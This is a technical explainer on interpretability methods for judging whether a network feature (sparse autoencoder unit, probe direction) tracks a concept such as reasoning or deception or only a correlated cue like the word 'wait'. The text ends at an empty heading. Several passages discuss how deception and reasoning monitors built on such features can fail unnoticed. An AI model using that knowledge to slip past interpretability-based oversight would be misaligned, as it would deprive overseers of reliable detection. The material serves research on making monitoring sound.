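# How to tell which concept a neural network feature represents when a simpler cue occurs alongside it

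## What it means for a feature to represent one of two things that occur together

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by computing many layers of intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to use those numbers to explain what networks do. They look for features, which are parts of the network whose value rises when the input has some recognisable property. They have found features that respond to programming code and to arithmetic, and they hope to find features for more abstract properties, such as reasoning or lying. But when an abstract property nearly always occurs with a simpler one, the feature's value rises when both are present, so observing it on ordinary text does not show which one it represents.

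Take reasoning. When a language model works through a problem in writing, its text fills up with words like "wait", "but" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describe where this can lead. A researcher compares each feature's activity on reasoning text with its activity on other text and keeps the features that differ most. A feature that detects the word "wait" and nothing else can score very well. Amplifying it can make the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then go back over its work more, since that is how its text tends to continue after the word. The feature now seems to control reasoning as well as detect it, yet it holds no information about the reasoning beyond one word. (The case is an illustration, though their experiments suggest that many real candidates behave much like it.)

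The distinction matters a good deal for monitoring, though hardly at all for sorting texts into two groups. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes one major hope for interpretability as detecting unsafe processing, including deception, that a model's outward behaviour does not reveal. A reasoning monitor built on the "wait" feature would miss any reasoning that doesn't use the word, and it would react to a message asking a friend to wait outside. It would also stop detecting reasoning if the next version of the model stopped writing "wait", and its old test scores would not reveal the failure. Lie-detection probes raise the same concern.

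### Activations, features and probes

An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network computes for a given input. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes one long list of numbers per token. This list is the vector x.

The simplest feature is a neuron, a single entry in such a list. Researchers also look at directions: choose a list of weights w, and the weighted sum w·x is the value of the feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to find useful directions without labelling any data. It is a second network that rewrites x as an approximate sum,

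x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where the d's are fixed directions from a large dictionary and the training procedure pushes most of the f's to zero on any one input. The SAEs that Ma and colleagues used for Google's Gemma 3 models have 16,384 units each. Each f is the activation of one unit, and researchers usually name a unit after looking at the texts that activate it most.

A probe needs labels. An investigator collects activations for texts labeled as, say, reasoning or not reasoning, and fits a simple classifier to them, usually p = σ(w·x + b). The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the text has the property.

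In this literature, "feature" can mean either the vehicle, which is the neuron or direction inside the network, or the content, which is the property of the input that the vehicle represents. Williams and colleagues draw this distinction from philosophy. From here on, "feature" means the vehicle. Its possible contents are the target concept, the property the investigator hopes to have found, and the proxy cue, the simpler property that could by itself explain the activations.

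### A thousand texts

Suppose an investigator has 1,000 texts, distributed like this:

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 490 | 10 |
| Concept absent | 10 | 490 |

A feature that fires exactly when the cue is present would still look like a good detector of the concept. It agrees with the concept on 980 of the 1,000 texts, or 98%. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, is also 0.98. Its Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, is about 6.9, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

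Comparing candidates by score can even make things worse. If a real concept detector is wrong at random on 3% of texts, and a cue detector agrees with the concept on more than 97%, an investigator who keeps the best-scoring feature will choose the cue detector over the concept detector.

The concept and the cue differ only in the 20 discordant texts, which contain one without the other. On those 20, the cue detector is wrong about the concept every time, for an AUROC of 0, while the noisy concept detector gets about 19 right. An investigator has to look at these texts specifically, because a random sample of 50 texts contains one discordant text on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Collecting more text of the same kind would not change the cue detector's overall score. Out of 50,000 texts, 1,000 would be discordant, and the cue detector would still score 98%.

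### Carrying information, being usable, being used

To decide which of two things a feature represents, one first has to settle what "represents" means, and the meaning varies between fields. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the meanings into three levels. At the lowest level, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. At the middle level, the information must also bear on the system's goals or be in a format that the rest of the system could use. A common test is whether a linear probe can extract it. At the top level, the system must actually use the information, so that the state causally affects later processing. The paper does not rank the levels, as each suits different research.

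The lowest level, however, does not help distinguish a concept from a cue. Information here means mutual information, I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), which is the uncertainty about a property Z minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation h is known. The concept is present in half of the thousand texts, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the pure cue detector's activation removes 0.86 of that bit. A pure concept detector carries just as much information about the cue, so at this level each detector represents both the concept and the cue.

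Baker and colleagues make the same complaint with an example from neuroscience. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. If carrying information were enough for representation, such a cell would simultaneously represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture. They add that an account based on information alone can't explain mistakes. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual field reaches left for a cup on the right. The natural explanation is that they misrepresent where the cup is, but their visual states carry as much information about the cup as they did without the glasses.

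Requiring that the information be used narrows down what a feature represents. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the printing works. The map's owner uses it to find their way around the streets and does nothing that depends on the ink, so the map represents only the streets. Similarly, what the "wait" feature represents depends on how later layers use its value. If a high value only makes a comma more likely as the next token, that fits a detector of the word. If it changes whether the model treats an answer as settled, and does so equally when the word is missing, that fits a detector of reasoning.

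### The disjunction problem

Error is the hard part to explain, and philosophers worked on it long before anyone studied the inside of a language model. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and suppose it represents dogs because dogs cause it. In poor light, a horse causes it too. In 1987, Jerry Fodor asked why this is a mistaken representation of a dog rather than a correct representation of "a dog, or a horse in poor light". He named this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that it applies fully to machine learning, where correlation between activations and the world cannot determine what the activations are about.

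When the "wait" feature fires on "wait for the bus", we could describe it as a reasoning detector making an error, a word detector working correctly, or a detector of "reasoning or the word 'wait'" working correctly. We can't tell which description is right from records of when the feature fires, because the descriptions differ only in which firings count as errors.

Fodor's problem has a second part. The causal chain from a dog to the brain passes through reflected light and an image on the retina, and causation alone does not determine that the brain represents the dog rather than one of these other links. In a language model, the chain from an argument to a feature always passes through tokens, so the feature's triggers can always be described in terms of tokens, however long and complicated the description. Nobody could rule out every conceivable pattern of words, which is one reason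 to name a particular simple cue as the rival and test that.

Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987, with a refinement in 1990. Horses trigger the state only because dogs do, so breaking the link with dogs would also break the link with horses, but not the other way round. The idea is attractive but hard to test in a network, because it concerns how the feature would have behaved if one of its two links had never formed.

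The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of a dog without believing anything false. Similarly, a reasoning feature might fire on a question about what reasoning is. This stray activation would be neither an ordinary false alarm nor proof that the feature follows a cue.

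### Function as the answer

Many philosophers answer Fodor by appealing to function. As Landau and Keren explain the theories of Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it gets that function from the history that shaped the system. If ancestors with the state did well because it helped them respond to dogs, then the state represents dogs, and it misrepresents a horse as a dog when a horse triggers it.

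Language models have no ancestors in that sense, which might matter for whether their features represent anything. In a famous thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a living person. The copy has the person's internal organisation but none of their history, so on a strict evolutionary theory its states represent nothing. Nicholas Shea's theory is less strict. Shea accepts that the copy has no settled contents at first, but holds that it can acquire them by interacting with the world, because learning from feedback also gives internal states functions. Training a network is learning from feedback, so the theory extends to networks fairly easily.

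In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned ideas of this kind into three criteria that an experimenter can test in a language model. The criteria apply to a property Z, a set of activations and a stated task.

*Information* holds if an investigator can train a probe g that predicts Z from the activations on inputs it has not seen before.

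Testing for *use* requires editing the activations so that every plausible probe for Z becomes less certain, while the predictions of probes for other properties stay roughly the same. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information. Suppose the model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an edit aimed at grammatical number brings both to 50%, that is evidence of use. If the 99% moves to "was" instead, it isn't, because the change is unrelated to number.

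*Misrepresentation* requires that the activations could in principle represent Z incorrectly. To test for it, an experimenter takes an input on which the model fails, pushes the activations towards the true value of Z and checks whether the output improves. Harding imagines a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If the model fails because its activations encode "waltzes" as a verb, then correcting only that encoding should raise the probability it assigns to "grammatical".

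The proxy cue makes the criterion of use hard to test. To show that a model uses information about reasoning, an experimenter has to edit that information without changing information about the word "wait". If a feature responds to both, the experimenter may not be able to change one without the other.

Not everyone accepts the third criterion. Yetman leaves it out, arguing that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A driver who always holds a perfect map the wrong way round will get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways does fine with a map that has only the highways right. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), who ask in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* what it would take for a model to have beliefs, find the criterion redundant for their purposes. However, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) analyzes a small network in which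 part of the circuit treats two different inputs as the same, and finds it natural to say that this misrepresentation helps explain the network's wrong label. An account of what a feature represents needs to allow for error here, because the concept reading and the cue reading differ only in which firings count as mistakes.

Even with an account of function and error, what a feature represents can remain undetermined, partly because it depends on the task. Baker and colleagues observe that the texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat whose task is to get through the maze, but relevant if its task is to find food, since it might climb a rough wall. Language models have several candidate tasks, because developers first train them to predict text and then tune them for other purposes. A detector of "wait" and a detector of reasoning are both useful for predicting the next word.

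Harding allows that when two properties occur together in the training data, and no edit can change the information about one while preserving the information about the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent. If the network never met a situation in which the difference mattered, nothing in its history gave the feature the function of representing one rather than the other, so the indeterminacy is not due to having run too few experiments. For milder cases, Harding mentions the remedy of finding inputs that have one property but not the other and running the interventions on those.

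### Three rungs of evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use this ladder in *Position* to check what claims interpretability experiments can support. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Here, h is the activations at some layer, y is whether the model refuses, and do(h := h′) means overwriting the activations with chosen values h′.

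| Rung | Question | Claim that a positive result permits | Claim that it does not permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations go with refusal? Is p(y given h) different from p(y)? | An observer can predict refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? Is p(y given do(h := h′)) different from p(y)? | Editing here changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the mechanism of refusal, or it will work on new kinds of attack |
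| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where the model complied, would other activations have made it refuse? | On this run, the edit would have caused refusal | The same holds for other prompts |

Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above, but published work often leaves unclear which rung a claim is on. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than their methods support, typically because of verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates". They attribute this to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

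The 98% agreement in the thousand texts is evidence of association, the bottom rung of Pearl's ladder. So is the label that a researcher gives an SAE unit after reading its top texts. Amplifying a feature is an intervention, which is the middle rung. A much simpler experiment also counts as an intervention in Pearl's sense. The researcher deletes "wait" from a text, keeps the argument as it was, and measures the feature again. This experiment changes the input and measures the activation.

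However, even interventional evidence may not show which concept a feature represents. If amplifying a feature makes a model write longer and more hesitant solutions, that is sound evidence that the feature affects the output, but we would expect the same effect from a feature for reasoning and from a feature for the word "wait".

### What the evidence can tell apart

Joshi and colleagues borrow some terms from statistics to describe this second kind of gap. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that we can't tell apart through any available interaction with the model. Evidence can show which class contains the right hypothesis, but not which hypothesis in that class is right.

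The thousand texts make this concrete. Here are four simple readings of a feature and what each predicts.

| The feature responds to | Concept and cue | Concept only | Cue only | Neither | Agreement with concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the concept | fires | fires | silent | silent | 100% |
| the cue | fires | silent | fires | silent | 98% |
| either one | fires | fires | fires | silent | 99% |
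| the two together | fires | silent | silent | silent | 99% |

All four readings make the same predictions on the 980 texts where concept and cue agree, so those texts can't distinguish them. The ten texts with only the concept separate "the concept" and "either one" from "the cue" and "both." The ten texts with only the cue then separate the two readings within each pair.

A real feature may respond to both the concept and the cue, to different degrees. Let C be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, let K be the same for the cue, and suppose the feature's value is αC + βK plus noise that averages zero. In texts where C and K are always equal, the value is (α + β)C plus noise, so even unlimited text of this kind can only determine the sum α + β. Estimating α and β separately requires texts where the concept or the cue appears alone, for which the feature's average value is α or β,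 respectively.

Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up will not show a difference, but a magnet will. Their example from language is sentiment and topic. If topic changes every time sentiment changes in the data, a method that learns from those changes cannot recover either one separately. Investigators can only distinguish between things that vary separately in their data, so even a feature that passes every test against the word "wait" might still follow some other cue, such as numbered steps, that the tests did not vary.

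They go further and hold that determining precisely what a feature means takes evidence from the counterfactual rung, which they consider largely out of reach without controlled supervision. Choosing between a concept and one named cue is less demanding than giving a full account of a feature's meaning, since it only requires evidence from cases where the two readings predict different results.

### The possible verdicts

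An investigator who starts with two readings can end up with any of five.

- The feature represents the concept. It fires when the concept is present without the cue, and stays silent when the cue appears alone.
- It represents the cue, with the opposite pattern.
- It represents a mixture, so that concept and cue each contribute something. Ma and colleagues say explicitly that their own tests do not rule out features of this sort, and there is no reason to expect a network to keep the two apart if they nearly always arrive together.
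- It represents a broader property that covers both. A feature for hesitation would fire on careful reasoning without the word "wait", and on "wait" in everyday conversation. In the table above it looks the same as "either one". Separating them takes a new kind of text that has neither the concept nor the cue but does have the broader property, for instance a story in which someone stops at a door and turns back.
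- Its reading changes with context. The feature might follow the word in chat messages and the reasoning in mathematics. Averaged over both kinds of text this gives middling values, which an investigator could easily mistake for a mixture, so the results have to be broken down by setting.

If a promising feature turns out to detect only "wait", the network may still represent reasoning somewhere else. As Ma and colleagues note, information about reasoning may be spread across many features, or take a form that no single direction captures.

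## Why training and analysis tools often pick out the cue

Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and the network's own training all tend to favour a simple, stable signal over a complicated one that occurs with it, though for different reasons. An investigator therefore has reason to suspect the cue before running any tests.

### What sparsity does to a concept with many forms

To keep most units at zero, SAE training commonly adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the unit values, to the squared error of the reconstruction. Ma and colleagues worked out what this penalty does in a simplified model of reasoning text, where the activation is

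h = a·v₁ + b·g.

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue, such as the word "wait", which has the same strength a in every reasoning text. The vector g represents the reasoning itself and varies from text to text, because people can phrase the same argument and divide it into steps in many ways. It is a random vector in k − 1 further directions, all at right angles to v₁ and to each other. Each coordinate of g is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/(k − 1), so the expected squared length of g, its energy, is 1 however many directions there are.

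Now give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one unit for each of the k directions. Without a penalty it would reproduce h exactly. With the penalty, it has to choose unit values z₁, …, zₖ that minimise

‖h − (z₁v₁ + … + zₖvₖ)‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₖ|).

Because the directions are at right angles, this problem splits into k separate ones. Each is to minimise (xᵢ − zᵢ)² + λ|zᵢ|, where xᵢ is the coordinate of h along vᵢ. For positive zᵢ the slope is 2(zᵢ − xᵢ) + λ, which is zero at zᵢ = xᵢ − λ/2. If xᵢ is positive but less than λ/2, that point would be negative, and the best choice is zᵢ = 0. Negative coordinates behave the same way with the signs reversed. Statisticians call this rule soft-thresholding. It moves each coordinate towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is less than λ/2.

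The cue's coordinate is a, so it comes out as a − λ/2. The concept's coordinates have a standard deviation of only σ = b/√(k − 1), which shrinks as the number of directions grows, while the threshold stays where it is. Let u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b), the threshold measured in standard deviations. Averaging what survives over the normal distribution gives

surviving concept energy = 2b²[(1 + u²)(1 − Φ(u)) − uφ(u)] ≤ 2b²φ(u)/u,

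where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The bound follows from the standard inequality 1 − Φ(u) ≤ φ(u)/u, and it falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, so that cue and concept start with equal energy, and spread the concept over 100 directions. The threshold is 0.25, and the cue keeps 0.75 of its value. The concept's coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.1, so u = 2.5. The bound allows at most 1.4% of the concept's energy to survive, and the exact formula gives 0.24%. The loss depends strongly on how many forms the concept takes:

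| Directions the concept is spread over | Cue value kept | Concept energy kept, upper bound | Concept energy kept, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 74% | 24% |
| 25 | 0.75 | 29% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.4% | 0.24% |

With 100 directions, about one concept unit fires on a typical reasoning text, usually a different one each time. Each concept unit fires on just over 1% of reasoning texts, while the cue unit fires on all of them. A search for the units that best separate reasoning from other text will therefore return the cue unit.

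Some SAEs have no penalty and keep the K largest coordinates. The cue is almost certain to be among them here, since it is ten times the standard deviation of the others. For the concept, Ma and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the expected share of energy kept is at most K(2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)/(k − 1). With K = 5 and 100 directions, the bound is 63% and the true share is about 23%, so the SAE keeps a fair amount of the concept. The bound falls to about 1% only when the concept has 10,000 directions.

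The model assumes that g averages to zero, meaning that reasoning has no direction of its own that recurs from text to text. If every reasoning text also contained a fixed amount c along v₂, the unit for v₂ would activate at about c − λ/2, and if c were as large as a, it would survive as well as the cue does. The theorem therefore covers only concepts without a stable direction, and how much it tells us about real SAEs depends on whether reasoning is such a concept, which the theorem leaves open.

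The theory's dictionary is also fixed in advance, whereas a real SAE learns its directions. If arguments fall into recurring kinds, such as splitting into cases or checking an answer, training might produce a unit for each kind, though these units would detect kinds of reasoning rather than reasoning in general. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, which tested real features by inserting cue words and paraphrasing.

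### Absorption

An SAE can fail to detect a concept consistently even when the concept has a stable direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied pairs of properties in which one implies the other, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. An SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by using one unit to represent both properties when they occur together. If the two properties have perpendicular directions of length 1, firing a separate unit for each at value 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single unit pointing halfway between them, at value √2, reproduces the same activation with a penalty of 1.41λ. The SAE therefore learns a "short" unit that also supplies the "starts with S" direction, and the "starts with S" unit does not fire on that one word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

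In a toy setting with four known properties, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. In data where property 1 occurred only alongside property 0, the unit for property 0 stopped firing whenever property 1 was present, and the unit for property 1 took over property 0's direction.

The same thing happens in SAEs trained on language models. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, unit 6510 of one SAE looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but unit 1085 does. Unit 1085's direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as unit 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting unit 1085 to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other unit. After Chanin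 and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from unit 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, with more in wider or sparser SAEs.

Absorption could badly mislead someone looking for a concept. In a slightly changed version of the previous section's thousand texts, the concept is present in 500 texts and the cue in 490 of those, so the cue never appears without the concept. If the cue's unit absorbed the concept completely, the concept's own unit would fire only on the 10 concept texts that lack the cue. Its AUROC would be 0.51, barely better than guessing, while the cue's unit would score 0.99. Anyone ranking units by score would discard the original concept detector.

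Absorption occurs only when a concept has its own direction and a cue implies it. The theorem of Ma and colleagues requires neither condition. In their model, the concept largely disappears from the SAE's description, whereas in absorption another unit still represents it. That unit fires like a cue detector but adds both the cue and the concept to the reconstruction, so its inputs and its effects suggest different interpretations. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on spelling, where the right answer is known for every word. It is harder to say how often absorption happens to concepts like reasoning or deception, because nobody has an equally reliable list of where they occur.

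### Why a probe uses features it doesn't need

A probe trained on labels for the concept can still use the cue, even under ideal conditions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, assuming that the concept and the cue occupy separate coordinates of the activations and that the concept's coordinates alone are enough to classify every training text correctly.

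The reason lies in what training optimises. A max-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Suppose a text's activation has a concept coordinate and a cue coordinate, and the training set contains these two kinds of reasoning text, together with their mirror images as texts without reasoning:

| Reasoning text | Concept coordinate | Cue coordinate | Distance from boundary, concept-only probe | Distance from boundary, probe weighting both equally |
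|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint reasoning, with "wait" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Obvious reasoning, without "wait" | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify every training text correctly. The smallest distance from a text to the decision boundary is 1 for the concept-only probe and 1.41 for the probe that also uses the cue, so max-margin training produces the second. Its boundary is closer to the obvious cases than the concept-only probe's is, but farther from the faint ones, which determine the smallest distance. Because it uses the cue, the trained probe misclassifies faint reasoning without "wait", at (0.5, −1), which the concept-only probe classifies correctly.

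In general, the probe will give the cue some weight whenever the cue separates the classes among the points closest to the concept-only boundary, even if it doesn't track the concept anywhere else. In the table, the cue points the wrong way for half the kinds of text.

Most researchers train probes by logistic regression, which doesn't explicitly maximise a margin. But when a linear boundary can separate the data, logistic regression approaches the max-margin solution if training runs long enough, under mild conditions. Probe data are often separable because a language model's activations have thousands of coordinates and there are fewer texts than coordinates. Early stopping and regularisation can change the solution, so we can't use the theorem to predict how much weight a particular probe will give the cue.

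Kumar and colleagues experimented on a real network, a classifier that judged whether one sentence contradicts another and made no use of negation words. They used probes to find directions for negation in its activations and repeatedly deleted those directions. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance when negation and contradiction were correlated in the data, but not when they were uncorrelated. The probes for negation had evidently picked up features of contradiction as well.

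Kumar and colleagues also propose a score for the problem, the absolute value of 1 − A/A\*. A is the probe's accuracy on the discordant texts, and A\* is the accuracy on those texts of a clean probe, trained only on texts that all have the cue or all lack it. If the clean probe gets 19 of the 20 discordant texts right and the ordinary probe gets 15, the score is 0.21. But the clean probe can be hard to train. Only 10 of the thousand texts have the cue without the concept, so a probe trained on texts with the cue would have just 10 negative examples.

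### Weights and patterns

Probe weights can also mislead when the cue is unrelated to the concept. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and assumed the largest weights showed where the signal was. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a counterexample with two channels. One records the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and the other records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, s = x₁ − x₂, so the weights are 1 and −1. The second channel's weight is as large in size as the first's, even though that channel contains no signal.

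A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal, and a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In a language model, the filter is the direction w that a probe uses to read a concept, and the pattern is the direction in which the concept changes the activations. In the heartbeat example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

For linear models there is a formula for getting from one to the other,

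pattern = Σₓ w / (wᵀΣₓw),

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations. (Researchers who turned brain recordings into audible speech in *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* used it to find which areas their decoder relied on.) A second example from Haufe and colleagues shows it at work. Two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel differs between them. Within each class, the channels have variances 1.02 and 0.15 and covariance −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio 1 to 2, giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, because it helps to cancel noise. Counting the difference between the classes, the first channel's total variance is 1.02 + 2.25 = 3.27. Multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, 2) gives (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0), and dividing by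 wᵀΣₓw = 2.67 gives (1, 0), which is the correct pattern.

With two classes, the pattern is proportional to the difference between their average activations, which is easier to compute than a probe. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared this difference with probe weights in image classifiers. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and measured each concept's true direction as the change in activations between otherwise identical images with and without it. At every convolutional layer of one network, on all three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the probe weights were. The probe weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

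A correlated cue is a different matter. In the original thousand texts, the cue appears in 98% of texts with the concept and 2% of texts without it. If each contributes its own pattern to the activations, the difference of averages is

concept pattern + 0.96 × cue pattern.

Averaging removes variation unrelated to the concept but keeps nearly all of a cue that occurs alongside the concept. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) starts from pattern directions computed this way and treats separating correlated concepts as a further task.

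### Simple properties take up more of the activations

Apart from any bias in the tools, networks themselves tend to represent simple properties more strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two unrelated properties of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and got them right on lists they had never seen.

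*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up aimed at neuroscientists, reports that the easy property accounted for over half of the variation in activations in the hidden layer just before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%. Most neurons that carried information about the hard property still responded more to the easy one. If the same holds for "wait" and reasoning, a neuron that carries information about reasoning could look as if it only detects the word.

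Networks learn easy properties first, which explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard property before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest arises because a network can compute a hard property in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and the two methods produce different activations. Counting every pattern of the relevant inputs, and also training the hard property first, closed the gap. Rarer properties also took up less of the activations, with those present in 10% of the training examples taking up less than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

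This bias affects the tools. An SAE's training penalises squared error, so failing to reproduce a property that accounts for 5% of the variation adds a tenth as much to the penalty as failing to reproduce one that accounts for 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may neglect important properties for this reason, though they did not test any SAEs. They trained new classifiers on their networks' activations, using labels that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both properties equally when both were weak predictors, but much more on the easy one when both were strong. The strong case applies to a concept and cue that agree on 98% of texts.

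Suppose that in the thousand texts the concept and the cue each shift the activations by 1 along their own direction, with random noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. A probe that uses the standard linear discriminant, the classifier in Haufe and colleagues' second example, would get 53% of the discordant texts right, which is close to chance. If the concept instead accounted for a tenth as much variation as the cue, accuracy on those texts would fall to 20%, because the cue would move the probe's output about nine times as far as the concept does.

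The bias towards simple properties has exceptions. Image networks with residual connections (links that let information skip layers) represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour faster. Some small networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, slightly favoured the hard property. All of these networks had to output both properties, whereas a language model only has to predict text, so it may be less likely to compute the concept at all.

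A network can still make full use of a property it represents weakly. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the hard property's direction, they could flip the network's answer about that property without changing its answer about the easy one. This took a smaller shift than flipping the answer about the easy property.

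## Drawing up the rival readings from activation records

The first step is to list every property that could explain when the feature fires. To make the list, an investigator runs a large body of ordinary text through the network and records the feature's value at every token. This record is rarely enough to show which reading is right, but it is easy to make and often reveals a cue that nobody had thought of.

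### Reading down from the strongest examples

Most investigators start with the twenty or so passages on which the feature reaches its highest values. A passage often ranks this high because it contains everything the feature responds to at once, so these passages tend to support several readings equally well. If all twenty are long mathematical solutions in which the writer says "wait" and corrects a mistake, the feature could represent reasoning, self-correction, mathematics or the word "wait".

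Weaker activations help separate these readings. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) collected up to ten top examples of each feature plus five from each quartile of its nonzero values. An investigator can do the same and add passages on similar subjects where the feature stays at zero. Finding passages about people waiting for buses in the lowest quartile would suggest that the feature represents the word, and finding proofs without hesitation there would suggest something closer to reasoning.

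Reading further down the activation records also reveals rarer uses. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, which a list of twenty top examples could easily miss. There is no agreed point at which to stop reading. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Whether that neuron has one function or several depends partly on how far down one reads.

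### Ranking tokens and short phrases

Reading examples is slow, and people see what they expect to see. It helps to have a program go through the whole record and compute the feature's mean value on each distinct token, leaving out tokens that occur only a few times. Suppose a record of a million tokens gives this ranking:

| Token | Occurrences | Mean activation | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
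| wait | 400 | 6.0 | 60% |
| hmm | 100 | 4.0 | 10% |
| hold | 300 | 1.0 | 7.5% |
| actually | 1,000 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| all others | 998,200 | 0.0004 | 10% |

The token concentration ratio measures this by dividing the activation on the k top-ranked tokens by the activation on all tokens. With k = 4, the ratio here is 0.90, although those four tokens make up less than 0.2% of the text.

A high ratio is a good reason to list the word, but it doesn't rule out the concept. The next step is to split the occurrences of "wait" by context. If the mean activation is 6.2 in the 300 that come from reasoning and 5.4 in the other 100, the feature mostly follows the word. If the means are 7.8 and 0.6, the feature also depends on the reasoning context. Both cases average to 6.0 overall, so they produce the same ranking and ratio.

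Looking only at single tokens can also obscure the real trigger. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found a neuron labeled "days of the week" that also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". It often didn't fire on weekdays that appeared without "on". Ranking two-word and three-word phrases would reveal such a pattern. Ranking the preceding tokens is useful too, because an activation can depend on all the text so far, and a feature may fire a token or two after its cue.

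### Cues that aren't words

A low concentration ratio rules out little, because many cues belong to no particular token. These are the usual ones, with examples of how each could pass for a concept:

| Cue | How it could mislead | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Worked solutions run longer than plain answers | Number of tokens so far and in the whole text |
| Layout | Numbered steps accompany reasoning, lettered options accompany exams | Line breaks, list markers, symbols |
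| Position | The feature fires mainly at the start or end of a text | Index of each token |
| Register | The reasoning texts come from textbooks, the others from chat | Source of the text, or a rating of its formality |
| Likelihood | False statements may be less predictable than true ones | The model's own probability for each token |
| Prompt template | All the deceptive examples share one set of instructions | Which template each text uses |

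As an extreme example of the position cue, Delisle and Tan found 62 SAE features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that fire almost exclusively on the marker at the beginning of a text. An investigator who averages activations over whole texts would miss this pattern.

### Automated labels

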